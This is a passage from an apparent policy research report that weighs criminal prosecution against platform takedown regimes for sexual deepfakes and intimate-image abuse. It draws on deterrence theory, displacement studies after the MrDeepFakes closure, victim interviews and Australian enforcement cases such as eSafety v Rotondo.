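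These calculations start when someone posts the picture, while the legal deadlines start with a report or notice. Joanne found the forum page after nine days. If its views faded as slowly as a YouTube video's, removal 24 hours after her report would prevent about 45% of the eventual views, and removal after 48 hours about 42%. If views halved every day, either deadline would prevent 0.1% or less. Shortening the deadline by a day would do little for her. Finding the picture on the first day would do far more, since even a 48-hour removal would then prevent 85% of views in the slow case.

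Records from TikTok also suggest that much of the delay comes before anyone reports an image. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed removal decisions that platforms submitted to an EU database in 2024. For 12,271 intimate images that TikTok had classed as illegal, the expected time from posting to removal was about six days. Yet most large platforms report a median response of less than 24 hours once someone notifies them. Both figures rely on the companies' own records, and the six-day estimate gives little weight to the longest delays.

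Counting views is also a crude way to measure harm. A thousand views by strangers may matter less to Joanne than one by her employer, who might not look her up until she applies for a promotion two years later. Removal after a month would prevent very few views in a fast-moving feed but could still prevent the one by her employer.

### How copies change the calculation

If the five copies of Joanne's picture attracted equal audiences and only the social network deleted its copy, removal would prevent a fifth as many views as deleting all five. In the slow illustration, the benefit of acting at 24 hours would fall from 50% to 10%. Before the main audit, Li and colleagues tested whether reporting one post on X would also bring down a duplicate. The duplicate stayed up, even when the same account had posted both. The new American duty to look for identical copies covers only a platform's own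 service.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* that people can also keep uploading a picture long after the original perpetrator has lost interest. The former member could also make 20 new fakes of Joanne in a few minutes, and she would have to find and report each one.

Early removal can also prevent people from making copies, which makes it more valuable than a simple halving calculation suggests. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this using Twitter discussions in which posts prompted further posts. In a typical discussion under the hashtag #climatescam, each post led directly to 0.75 others on average. Those led to more in turn, so a single post grew into a chain of four on average (1/(1 − 0.75) = 4).

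They estimated that removing every harmful post 24 hours after it appeared would cut the total by 29%. This implies that the average number of direct follow-ups per post would fall only from 0.75 to about 0.65, but the whole chain would shrink from four posts to about 2.8, because each post that never appears also has no follow-ups. Removal after a day still helps because the model allows a few reactions to arrive much later. The typical post in these discussions drew half of its direct follow-ups within about seven minutes, and if the remainder had kept halving at that pace, there would have been almost none left to prevent after 24 hours. Under #americafirst, where each post led to fewer others, the estimated reduction was only 13%.

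Truong and colleagues found a larger effect when they simulated illegal posts on a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal within a day on average cut views by about 60%, and removal within nine hours cut them by roughly 95% or more. But their simulation deletes a post from every user's feed at once, and Schneider and Rizoiu assume that every harmful follow-up also comes down within 24 hours. Both assumptions are too optimistic for Joanne's case, because she knows about only two of the copies and the man blackmailing her can upload his copy again whenever he likes.

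## Whether legal pressure reduces abuse or moves it

Removing an abusive image can only limit the damage after someone has posted it. Legal pressure could do more if it deterred people from making and posting these images, or closed the sites where they gather to do so. But the threat may be too weak to deter anyone, or people may move to another site or tool.

### How big the threat is

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the economist Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in some other way. The threat of punishment enters this calculation as a cost. In the simplest version:

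expected penalty = chance of punishment × severity of punishment

The chance that an act of image-based abuse is punished is the product of the reporting, charge and conviction rates. Police in England and Wales recorded a charge rate of 4.8%. If we assume that 10% of acts reach the police and that courts convict 80% of the people charged, the chance of punishment is 0.10 × 0.048 × 0.80, or about 0.38%. If everyone convicted received two years in prison, the English maximum for threats, the expected penalty would be about 3 days in prison per act.

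| Scenario | Chance of punishment | Sentence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.38% | 2 years | About 3 days |
| Sentence doubled | 0.38% | 4 years | About 6 days |
| Charge rate doubled to 9.6% | 0.77% | 2 years | About 6 days |
| Charge rate raised to 20% | 1.6% | 2 years | About 12 days |

The actual expected prison time is probably shorter, because courts often impose milder penalties than prison, as they did in most of the Victorian cases. Under the same assumptions, the expected prison time for making a sexual deepfake in England, where the maximum is six months, is less than a day.

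In this calculation, doubling either the charge rate or the sentence length doubles the result, but there is much more room to raise the charge rate. Police in Cheshire already charge suspects at more than twice the average rate. Parliament would have to raise the two-year term to more than eight years to match the last row through sentencing alone.

People also seem to respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believed this, though no prominent theory explained it. Daniel Nagin reviewed later research in *Deterrence* and largely agreed. In Florida, for example, young people's offending hardly changed when they turned 18 and faced adult courts and harsher penalties. California's "three strikes" law, which imposed 25 years or more in prison for a third strike, did reduce arrests by about 20%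 among people with two strikes, but the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay in an experiment with people who had not paid court fines.

Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension matters most. An arrest can damage someone's friendships, family relationships and standing at work, whatever a court decides later. This makes the English figures look a little less hopeless, because police identified a suspect in at least 61% of recorded offences. If police hear about 10% of acts, the chance of being identified is about 6%, roughly 16 times the chance of conviction. A former partner might fear a visit from the police more than the sentence, but the man who posted Joanne's picture on an anonymous forum probably doesn't expect the police to visit.

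The studies behind these conclusions concerned crimes such as theft and gun violence, so applying them to image-based abuse takes some judgement. Offenders also act on the risk they perceive, which may be very different from the actual risk.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was almost certain to become law because President Trump had already indicated support. A week later, the deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes shut down. The site attributed its closure to lost data and a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service, in a homepage notice reproduced in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). 404 Media, in *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, could not establish why the site had closed. The provider may have been reacting to the Act, but nobody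 has confirmed this.

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) describes a community with its own sellers, tutorials and collections of face images. Its members also relied on open-source software and free cloud computing, which they could still use after the site closed. MrDeepFakes itself opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit banned the forum where sexual deepfakes began, as Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) report in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*.

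Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the House vote and the closure as one event and measured what followed on three other sites. They call two of the sites Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes of well-known adults, and Website B is an image board where users categorize their own uploads. On the third site, 4chan, they studied the "Adult Requests" board. In a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads there, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

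A simple before-and-after count could mislead, because traffic on a pornography site rises and falls for many reasons. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control, which works like this:

1. Count the weekly posts in the section that contains deepfakes.
2. Find a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections that followed the same path before 28 April.
3. Calculate the same weighted average for the 23 weeks after that date, as an estimate of what the deepfake section would have done without the event. If it predicts 1,000 posts in a week and users make 1,700, the estimated effect is 700.
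4. Repeat the exercise for each of the other sections, pretending that the event was aimed at it. If the deepfake section departs furthest from its prediction, chance is a less likely explanation.

In the last step, they ranked the sections by the average squared gap after the event divided by the average squared gap before it. A section scores highly if its prediction was good before April and poor afterwards. The *p*-value is the section's rank divided by the number of sections compared.

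| Section | Average weekly gap | Rank | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
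| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests": posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The increase equals roughly half of the average weekly posts over the study period in Website A's section, about a third on 4chan, and about a ninth in Website B's AI category. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that legal pressure and the loss of a major site mainly moved activity elsewhere and did not reduce it.

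### Whether the vote and the closure caused the increase

The study is good evidence that posting on these sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the law or the closure caused the growth.

Posts on Website A began to exceed the predicted number in mid-March, more than a month before the vote and too early to be explained by users leaving a site that closed in May. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the American law, or reacted to a British deadline of 16 March for services to assess the risk of illegal content. When they moved the assumed date of the event back to 16 March, the estimated effect hardly changed (763 posts a week), but the after-to-before ratio rose from 79 to 635, which makes March a better starting point than April. However, few users of a pornography forum were probably following British compliance deadlines, so something else may have started the rise.

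Better AI tools are an obvious alternative explanation for growth in a deepfake section. Each new image generator could add to that section but would do little to increase the ordinary pornography that makes up most of the comparison sections. A synthetic control estimate of the law's effect would wrongly include this growth.

The 4chan result has a different problem, because an incident took the whole site down from 14 to 25 April, and it came back only three days before the vote. Activity on the request board was below the predicted level before the outage and rose above it soon afterwards. A backlog of requests could explain a few busy weeks but is unlikely to explain five months. The test also compared only ten boards, so the lowest *p*-value it could produce was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

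On Website B, only the broadest category, "AI-generated", grew, and it can include pictures of people who don't exist. "Fakes", the category for images altered to look like someone else, showed no significant change. Some users may also have switched labels after hearing about the law.

Even if the event did cause the growth, displacement can explain only part of it. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in its seven years, or about 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Its extra contributors add up to about 2,500 over 23 weeks, while only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepFakes. These comparisons are rough, because MrDeepFakes was probably busier in its last years and the count of newly active contributors includes people returning after two months away. Still, most of the extra activity must have come from people who had not posted on MrDeepFakes, perhaps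 including some of its viewers. The researchers counted posts and accounts on each site but did not track individuals between sites, so they could not see who had moved.

Nobody has measured the whole market before and after the closure either. The available figures point in different directions:

- Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that traffic to ten leading nudify sites was only 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier. Visits to the main domain of one of them, Clothoff, more than doubled, so several of the others must have lost visitors.
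- Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found that new tools quickly replaced those that disappeared.
- In February and March 2026, researchers found 38 sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes, most of them holding thousands of files, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). There is no comparable count from before the closure, so this can't show whether the number of sites grew.

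The study's timing also greatly limits what it can show about removal. Its data end more than six months before the first conviction under the act and more than seven months before the 48-hour rule took effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites. They tested whether passing a law and losing one large site would reduce posting elsewhere, before the law required any platform to remove anything.

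The rule may affect the three sites very differently now that it applies. Website B generally seems to honour removal requests and keeps a list of more than 700 people and publishers whose material it won't host. Website A seems to ignore even copyright complaints, and its registration records point to Belize. On 4chan, posts disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could process a removal request. If the rule works on sites like Website B, some of their users may move to sites like Website A.

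### What forum users say about the law

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines what people who make sexual deepfakes say to each other. It draws on 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread where people post such images and share the tools for making them, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about AI pornography. The data run from June to November 2025, when the American offences were in force but the 48-hour rule had not yet taken effect.

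Many users knew about the law and dismissed it. In October, one asked whether the authorities had arrested anyone under the new American act. Another replied that they had not, and that people still posted celebrity fakes every day. Federal authorities had arrested James Strahler, later the first person convicted under the act, four months earlier, but an arrest can't deter users if nobody on the forum hears about it. The exchange fits the research on deterrence, since these users judged the law by the chance of being caught and thought that chance was close to zero.

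Others misunderstood the law, and an offence can't deter people who don't know it exists. In August, one commenter claimed that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain. He was partly right, because making it was not yet an offence in England and Wales, but sharing it already was.

The law changed how some people shared material. One user said he shared in groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because this "isn't technically covered in the law", though sharing in a private group is an offence in at least England. Long-standing members wrote 8% of the comments in the 4chan thread but made 34% of the references to Session. Another commenter said that a prolific creator, because he was American, distributed his files only by torrent, which spreads copies among users' own computers. Such people seem to respond to the legal risk by hiding better, which makes their material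 harder to remove.

However, these comments can't show how many people the law deterred, because someone who read about the act and stopped would not be posting in the thread. More than 95% of the posts were anonymous, so it is also impossible to tell whether most former members stayed, left or moved to Session.

### What people lose when they move

Even when abuse moves elsewhere, victims may be better off than before, because the move can make the tools harder to get. In May 2025, Civitai, a large library of AI image models, removed the models that users had built to imitate real people. Many of these were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a general model to reproduce one person's face and body. Mentions of such tools on the 4chan thread rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Yet one user complained in July that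 members now had to make LoRAs privately, and that he couldn't find any for two of the celebrities he wanted. The ban had removed the easiest source, but guides on the thread still led to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women.

Demand also doesn't always lead to abuse. On the thread, 17,702 comments asked someone to generate an image, and only 62 of them (0.4%) received a reply that provided one. The classification software misses some replies, and the request board that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied may work differently. But the 3,294 extra posts a week they found on that board include replies. At about 12 posts per thread, they amount to some 280 more threads, so they should not be counted as 3,294 extra deepfakes. Requests might rise when supply falls, because people who used to find ready-made videos on MrDeepFakes would have to ask for them.

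This scarcity may not last, since frustrated users can learn to make the images themselves. Medeiros and colleagues followed the small group of members who used a name. Seventy-one of them started posting AI-made images after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of the 71 had previously interacted with someone who taught others how to make them. The teaching may not have caused the change, because people who want to make deepfakes are also more likely to ask for lessons. Still, the pattern suggests that closing one site has a limited effect because users keep their skills and can teach others anywhere.

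The effect on a victim depends on who would have seen the image. If pressure on social networks moved the posts about Joanne to an obscure forum, strangers might still see them, but her swimmers' parents probably would not. A former partner who wants to humiliate someone in front of people she knows has few good substitutes for the networks those people use. Strangers look for celebrity fakes by name, so one site can replace another much more easily. The sites in the displacement study mostly serve people looking for pornography, so the study provides little evidence about abuse between people who know each other, which is the kind police most often record.

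### The parallel with FOSTA-SESTA

The United States had already tried to suppress an online sexual market through legal pressure on websites. In 2018, Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA, two bills against sex trafficking, and within two weeks two large sex advertising sites had stopped operating. A 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, as summarised by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law.

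The sequence closely resembles the one in 2025, and the study of FOSTA-SESTA is useful because it covers outcomes outside the websites. Its result is a reason not to treat the closure of a site as a success in itself. But people who sell sex usually need the income and must find clients somewhere, so they have a strong reason to move. Many people who post sexual deepfakes earn nothing from it, and some might lose interest if it became more trouble. Deepfakes are easier to move offshore, however, because they can be hosted and watched anywhere, whereas a sex advertisement has to reach clients nearby.

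Research on other online bans is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite studies in which bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them, and others in which communities regrouped elsewhere, often in less visible places. Both can happen after the same ban, so researchers need to look at both the original platform and the sites that gained users to judge whether it worked.

In September 2026, Manhattan prosecutors seized the domains of 12 deepfake sites, and the district attorney acknowledged that many more were operating (Lane 2026, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*). A researcher with traffic data for the seized sites and their competitors could estimate how much of the audience moved to the competitors and how much stopped visiting such sites.

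### Whether criminal law works slowly

A 23-week study could not detect the effect of a law that works over years by changing what people consider acceptable. A new offence gives schools and employers a reason to treat a fake nude as serious misconduct, and it lets a teenager tell a friend who suggests making one that it is a crime. Fear of disapproval from schools, employers and friends could then deter people whom the police will never investigate. Nagin argues that such informal consequences may far outweigh the formal penalty.

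Most people already disapprove of non-consensual intimate images, which is a difficulty for this argument. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) describes a comparatively firm moral and legal consensus against them. Surveys cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that people overwhelmingly condemn making and sharing them, although some are more lenient about viewing them. If so, a law against making or sharing them can do little to change public opinion, though attitudes to viewing may have more room to shift. Anonymous forum users also avoid the disapproval of people who know them. Norms seem more likely to matter among classmates and former partners, whose friends and families could find out.

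The best evidence so far for a deterrent effect comes from Shultz, who searched two dozen deepfake sites for the names of about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Legislators were less likely to appear on these sites if their country had an explicit law against sexual deepfakes. Shultz calls this a "mild deterrence effect". A national law could plausibly have this effect even though the sites are open to everyone, because most people who make fakes of a Danish politician are probably Danish. However, the results are preliminary and come from a single point in time. With only eight countries, one or two unusual countries could produce the pattern, and countries that pass such laws may differ in other ways, such as how well known their politicians are abroad. The pattern did not appear in Shultz's larger EU study.

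4chan shows little sign of change yet. Cui and colleagues still collected nearly 600 AI-made sexual items a day from one board in early 2026, when the American offences had applied for more than half a year. But that was before the first conviction in April and Strahler's 15-year sentence in September. If 4chan users judge the law by arrests, their behaviour should have started to change since then. Repeating the forum study with data from late 2026 would be an inexpensive way to test this.

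Slower changes would be harder to see. The repeated surveys that Umbach and colleagues propose could detect them if they also included questions on whether respondents have made or shared such images and whether their friends would object.

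## What victims say about each regime

Eleven of the 17 women in Huber's *Image-based sexual abuse* (2025) had reported the abuse to police in England or Wales, and only three felt officers had treated them with respect. One of the three knew the officer personally. Another had received a blackmail demand, and senior investigators took on her case. Of the other eight, one found the officers uninterested, and another met a kind officer who said nothing could be done.

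Huber carried out the interviews in 2016 and 2017. She also spoke to six charity workers and lawyers who helped victims, four police officers and a prosecutor, for a total of 28 people. Women who went to the police are overrepresented in the sample because Huber asked the Revenge Porn Helpline to look for them. Only two of the eight women she found without the helpline had reported the abuse.

*‘Devastating, like it broke me’* (Henry, Gavey and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with 25 victims in New Zealand. Researchers conducted them in 2017 and 2018 as part of a larger project that also included 25 victims each in Australia and the United Kingdom. They found participants through Facebook advertisements, flyers and support groups. Of the New Zealand participants, 23 were women, 18 were under 30, and few had gone to the police.

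Interviews like these are a good way to learn what people want and why, but the samples are too small and self-selected to show how common each wish is. The samples also include very few cases of sexual deepfakes and almost no men, who make most reports of sexual extortion.

### Whether removal comes first

In all three countries, the people interviewed cared most about getting posted images removed. Many saw removal as part of regaining control over their lives, and cared less about punishment. One British woman, whose former boyfriend had put her pictures on pornography sites, said she was not that bothered about seeing him in prison. She wanted the sites to stop publishing the pictures so that she could move on.

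This fits the official view in Australia. The Department of Infrastructure's *Factsheet online safety reform proposals image based abuse* describes rapid removal as the "ultimate aim" of eSafety's scheme. In its *Submission on the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024* (2024), eSafety defines the aim slightly more broadly, as reducing harm by removing material and restraining the people responsible.

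In the ten-country survey, removal had a much smaller lead over punishment as a reason for reporting (36.3% against 32.5%), and the margins of error overlap. However, many people who reported abuse probably had nothing online to remove. Only about 54% of all victims in the survey said someone had sent or shown their images, and some of those images would have been shown in person on a phone screen. If the people who reported were typical of all victims, and only those whose images were shared wanted a takedown, about two-thirds of that group wanted one.

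Removal is probably the main concern of people whose images are online, but not of victims in general. The evidence is also better on removal than on speed. Neither the interviews nor the survey covered whether people would prefer a slower, lasting removal to a fast one that might not last. Regulators face this choice when they decide how much to spend on deadlines and how much on hash matching.

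### What else victims want

For many people the first need is to stop a threat. eSafety cites a survey of 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49 that measured depression, anxiety and fear after different kinds of abuse:

| Experience | Moderate to severe depression or anxiety | Highly fearful for their safety |
|---|---|---|
| Someone threatened to share an image | 80% | 46% |
| Someone shared an image | 75% | 39% |
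| Someone took an image without consent | 67% | 28% |

These figures suggest that a threat is serious even if the image is never shared. They do not prove that threats do more damage than sharing, because threats often come from abusive partners, whose other behaviour also causes distress, and many people experience several kinds of abuse.

All 25 people in the New Zealand study wanted recognition of the harm done to them. In the ten-country survey, only 20.1% of those who reported gave recognition as a reason for doing so. These findings are compatible, because people can want recognition without expecting to get it from a platform's complaint form. Recognition may not need to come from an official. One British woman wrote to her former boyfriend two or three years later to explain what he had done to her. He admitted within minutes that it was wrong, and she described the exchange as a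 release.

Courts can also recognise the harm done to victims, though few cases reach a judge. Witt, Henry and Beard (2024), in *Judicial Constructions of Harm in Australian Image-Based Sexual Abuse Case Law*, examined 47 criminal and civil cases and found that judges widely recognised the serious harm to individual victims but said little about harm to society.

Victims disagree about punishment. Several women told Huber that the two-year maximum sentence was too low. One suggested about six years and objected that a man could leave prison after six months while the video was still online. Some people in the British interviews wanted a penalty short of prison, and one woman worried about ruining the life of a man who was only 20.

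Victims also disagree about anonymity. One woman told Huber that she would rather speak publicly, but would want anonymity if her pictures were still online. Another feared that if newspapers named her, readers would search for the images. The 2015 offence did not give victims automatic anonymity, but the offence that replaced it does, because the new one counts as a sexual offence.

| What a victim may want | What the criminal regime can offer | What the removal regime can offer |
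|---|---|---|
| Removal | Sometimes, through a warning, a seized device or a court order | Yes, on services that comply |
| An end to the threat | A warning or arrest, if police can identify the person | Little, beyond closing the blackmailer's account |
| Recognition | A public finding of guilt, in the few cases that end in conviction | A decision about the image, usually with no finding about the person |
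| Punishment | Yes, after a conviction | Usually none, though Australia has civil penalties |
| Privacy | Anonymity in the press, but police and lawyers may see the image | No public hearing, but moderators may see the image |

Joanne would need both regimes to get everything in the first column, and would have to deal with each separately. One woman in Huber's study felt that the police cared more about arresting the man than about helping her get rid of the images. Huber recommends training officers to advise on removal or refer people to a service that can help, which seems a cheap way to close part of this gap.

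### Why people withdraw from prosecutions

Police records in England and Wales do not show why so many victims withdraw, so the best current explanation comes from the Refuge caseworkers whose experience Jones describes.

Many of the women they support say officers blamed them, for instance by telling them they should not have shared the pictures. Some have to repeat their account to several people, or hear nothing for long periods. Others worry about how many officers will look at the images. This last worry is particular to image-based abuse, where the evidence is the images the victim wants nobody to see. Four women told Huber they wanted a female officer, and one of them did not want a man to see her pictures.

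Fear of retaliation is another reason. In the New Zealand study, about half of the participants described a wider pattern of abusive and controlling behaviour. A man who has threatened to publish a woman's pictures has a new motive to do it once he learns she has gone to the police. If officers return his phone without deleting the pictures, as Refuge's caseworkers have seen happen, he can still publish them.

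A victim who learns that a charge is unlikely could also reasonably decide that further interviews are not worth it. Since threats to share intimate images became a specific offence in 2021, Refuge's technology team has not supported any woman whose abuser was convicted of making one.

Huber heard much the same a decade earlier. Six of the women said the police had failed to keep them informed, and only one was happy with the communication. A charity worker recalled an officer calling a victim a "silly girl". Two of the four police officers accepted that colleagues' reactions could sound like blame, although one preferred to call it exasperation. The law has changed a great deal since then, but these complaints are about how officers behave, and a new offence does little to change that.

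Refuge did not survey the people who withdrew, so its evidence doesn't show which reason is most common. Its caseworkers mostly hear from women who need help with domestic abuse, rather than from people who withdrew because the problem was solved. In the British interviews, one problem was solved by a phone call. A man had posted fake pornographic pictures of his former girlfriend, and they were gone about 20 minutes after a police officer called him and threatened to search his computers. Police statistics would count this as a case without a charge, but the pictures came down faster than any of the legal deadlines for removal require. Other victims felt that a warning like this let the perpetrator escape punishment.

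Some of the causes look fixable. Regular updates and a single contact officer would cost little compared with an investigation. Attitudes are harder to change, and Huber doubts that awareness training would help, because earlier police training on sexual violence had little effect. Workload may also matter. An officer from a small unit told her that his team had time to follow each case from the first report to court, and he suspected that larger forces did not.

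### What removal demands of victims

Asking for removal avoids the police interview, but the victim has to do more of the work. She first has to find the images, which can mean searching pornography sites for pictures of her own abuse. People who support victims told the British interviewers that the search can itself be traumatic. One described finding a picture on three websites, running a reverse-image search and getting ten pages of results.

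Each report then takes effort. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers pretended to be victims and tried to report an image. They ran into obstacles and felt what the researchers call "white-page anxiety" when they had to describe the abuse. Reporting procedures also differ between platforms, so someone who has learned one form may have to learn another for the next platform.

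In Britain or the United States, Joanne would need to send separate reports to the forum, the social network and the search engine. Some forms ask for proof of identity, as X's did in the 2024 audit, so she might have to send her passport to a company that was already hosting a fake nude of her. If she later learned about the group chat, she would need to send a fourth report, and every new upload could require another.

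In Australia, a victim could fill in one form and leave eSafety to contact the services, which could make the scheme easier for her even if it took several days longer. A helpline that reports on a victim's behalf offers the same advantage, and hash matching can prevent some repeat reports. The 48-hour deadline does not reduce the number of forms she has to fill in.

Some fears remain even after an image is completely removed. One woman in the New Zealand study said the worst part was not knowing how long her image had been on Facebook or how many people had seen it. Another kept imagining that a stranger in the street would recognise her. A third did not know whether the man still had the pictures. A platform might be able to answer the first woman from its records, and telling victims how often people viewed an image would be a simple addition to a removal notice, though some might prefer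 not to know. Only someone with power over the man's devices can find out whether he still has the third woman's pictures.

The removal process also usually ends without a decision about who was responsible. Joanne could get everything she reported taken down and still meet the former member at the pool, with no official finding that he had done anything wrong.

### Whether either regime leaves people better off

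The most direct evidence is discouraging for both regimes. Umbach and colleagues asked victims which steps they had taken and whether each had helped. For every step, more victims called it unhelpful than helpful. The most common step, confronting the perpetrator, helped at most about half the time.

These answers date from mid-2023, before the American and British 48-hour rules existed. The ratings also combine successes and failures, so they do not measure how much a successful removal or prosecution helps. For example, a woman whose pictures came down in an hour and one who never got a reply would both count as having contacted a platform.

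Regulators' claims about victims' wellbeing rest on weaker evidence. eSafety writes that its scheme has enabled people to "regain control over their situation", but the research behind this used reports to the scheme and records of how staff handled them. Those records can show that a service deleted an image, but not whether the person slept better or went back to work. Eaton (2024), in *Victim‐survivors proposed solutions to addressing image‐based sexual abuse*, interviewed 36 American victims about the changes they wanted, so it also studied preferences rather than results.

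Recent publications can also contain old evidence. Huber's article appeared in 2025, about eight years after the interviews. The Revenge Porn Helpline's *Improving support for survivors of intimate image abuse* describes a joint project with the police that may provide newer evidence. The project is surveying adult victims about reporting and takedown, but the survey will probably reach mainly people who have already looked for help.

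None of these studies follows people who sought removal and people who went to the police over time to compare how they fare. Such a study would recruit people when they first contacted the police, a regulator, a helpline or a platform, before anyone knew the result. Researchers would measure distress, fear, work and satisfaction at the start and again after one, six and 12 months. They would also record whether the image was still online, whether the threats had stopped and whether police had charged anyone. The first measurement is essential because people with violent former partners may be more likely to call the police, and they could be more distressed a year later than those who sought removal, even if the police had helped them a great deal.

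Such a study would be expensive because so few cases lead to a charge. At a charge rate of 4.8%, researchers would need to recruit about 4,200 people who had gone to the police to get 200 whose cases led to a charge. That is about four-fifths of the offences that the 25 English and Welsh forces recorded in the year to June 2025. Testing help with removal would be much easier. When a helpline has more requests than its staff can handle, it could choose by lottery who gets a caseworker to send all the reports and who gets written instructions, then compare how the two groups are doing three months later.

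## What enforcement cases show about anonymous and offshore actors

In the second half of 2025, eSafety sent 567 complaint notifications about intimate images, and three-quarters led to removal, according to its briefing papers for a parliamentary hearing, *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026). Most of the failures involved pornography sites with hidden servers and no contact point, especially ones that publish hacked or leaked pictures. Bots ran some of the other difficult sites, often with no human moderator.

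That rate is well below the 98% that eSafety gave in July 2026, though the 98% may include later attempts. At the lower rate, about 140 notifications did not work. eSafety issues few formal removal notices about intimate images, and these need an address as much as informal messages do.

The cases that authorities publicise are different, because someone found a person, a company or a domain to act against. They show what a power can do and how long it takes, but not how often it works, since authorities rarely announce the investigations they drop. The 75% rate is a better guide to ordinary results, although it combines large social networks with sites whose operators hide.

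### A known man in another country

eSafety knew who Anthony Rotondo was and had his email address, but he apparently lived in the Philippines. Between November 2022 and May 2023 he posted 12 sexual deepfakes of six Australian public figures on MrDeepFakes, the site that closed in 2025. The dates below come from two judgments, Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023) and Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025).

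| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2022 | Rotondo posts the first deepfake |
| 5 May 2023 | eSafety emails him a removal notice and a remedial direction covering two of the women; he replies that evening that he does not live in Australia and the notice "means nothing to me" |
| 7–27 May 2023 | He posts six more deepfakes, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice |
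| 23 May 2023 | eSafety sends two infringement notices of A$3,300 each, which he does not pay |
| 10 October 2023 | He flies to Brisbane on holiday, and federal police tell eSafety |
| 19–20 October 2023 | eSafety sues, and a judge orders him to remove the images |
| 26 October 2023 | He emails confidential court papers and more deepfakes to eSafety and 49 other addresses, some of them apparently belonging to news organisations |
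| 27 October 2023 | Queensland police arrest him on unrelated charges |
| From 3 November 2023 | He gives eSafety his login details, and its staff remove the images |
| 6 December 2023 | The court fines him A$25,000 for contempt |
| 26 September 2025 | The court orders him to pay A$343,500 plus costs |

eSafety's removal notice gave Rotondo a day to take the images down, but they stayed up for another six months. The first two were online for almost a year. While he was abroad, the notice did nothing to help the women in the pictures and provoked him into posting more. He cooperated 24 days after landing in Brisbane.

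The judge accepted eSafety's submission that the images would probably never have come down without his help. The Act also lets eSafety send notices to the website and its hosting company, but eSafety evidently did not expect either to work on MrDeepFakes. Removal therefore depended on the man himself, who had told eSafety to get an arrest warrant and then came to Australia on holiday.

It is hard to say what changed his mind, because the civil penalty case was only one of several pressures on him. When he started cooperating, he was in custody on other charges and also faced punishment for contempt. On the day of his arrest, he still described deepfakes as a hobby and told police that every woman should "live in fear of a camera".

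The notice did raise the penalty. The judge set A$15,000 to A$18,500 for each of the six images Rotondo posted before he received it and A$35,000 for each of the six he posted afterwards, because by then he was deliberately defying the law. He also had to pay A$20,000 for ignoring the removal notice and another A$20,000 for ignoring the remedial direction. The theoretical maximum for each of these two failures was A$26.3 million, because every day of inaction counted as a separate breach.

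Rotondo told the court that he had no money. He offered no evidence, but the judge accepted that he was not well resourced. A large penalty against such a person works mainly as a warning to others, and it will probably worry people who live or own assets in Australia much more than people who don't.

### Nudify services that left Australia

On 2 September 2025, eSafety sent a formal warning to a British company that ran some of the world's most visited nudify sites. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) found that the company had broken an industry standard because it had no effective systems to stop people making sexual material of children. The sites had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. eSafety later said that they advertised that they could undress "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option.

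On 27 November (the date Cyber Daily gives), 86 days after the warning, eSafety announced that the company had blocked Australians from three of its services. The warning carried no fine, but eSafety could then have sought a court penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

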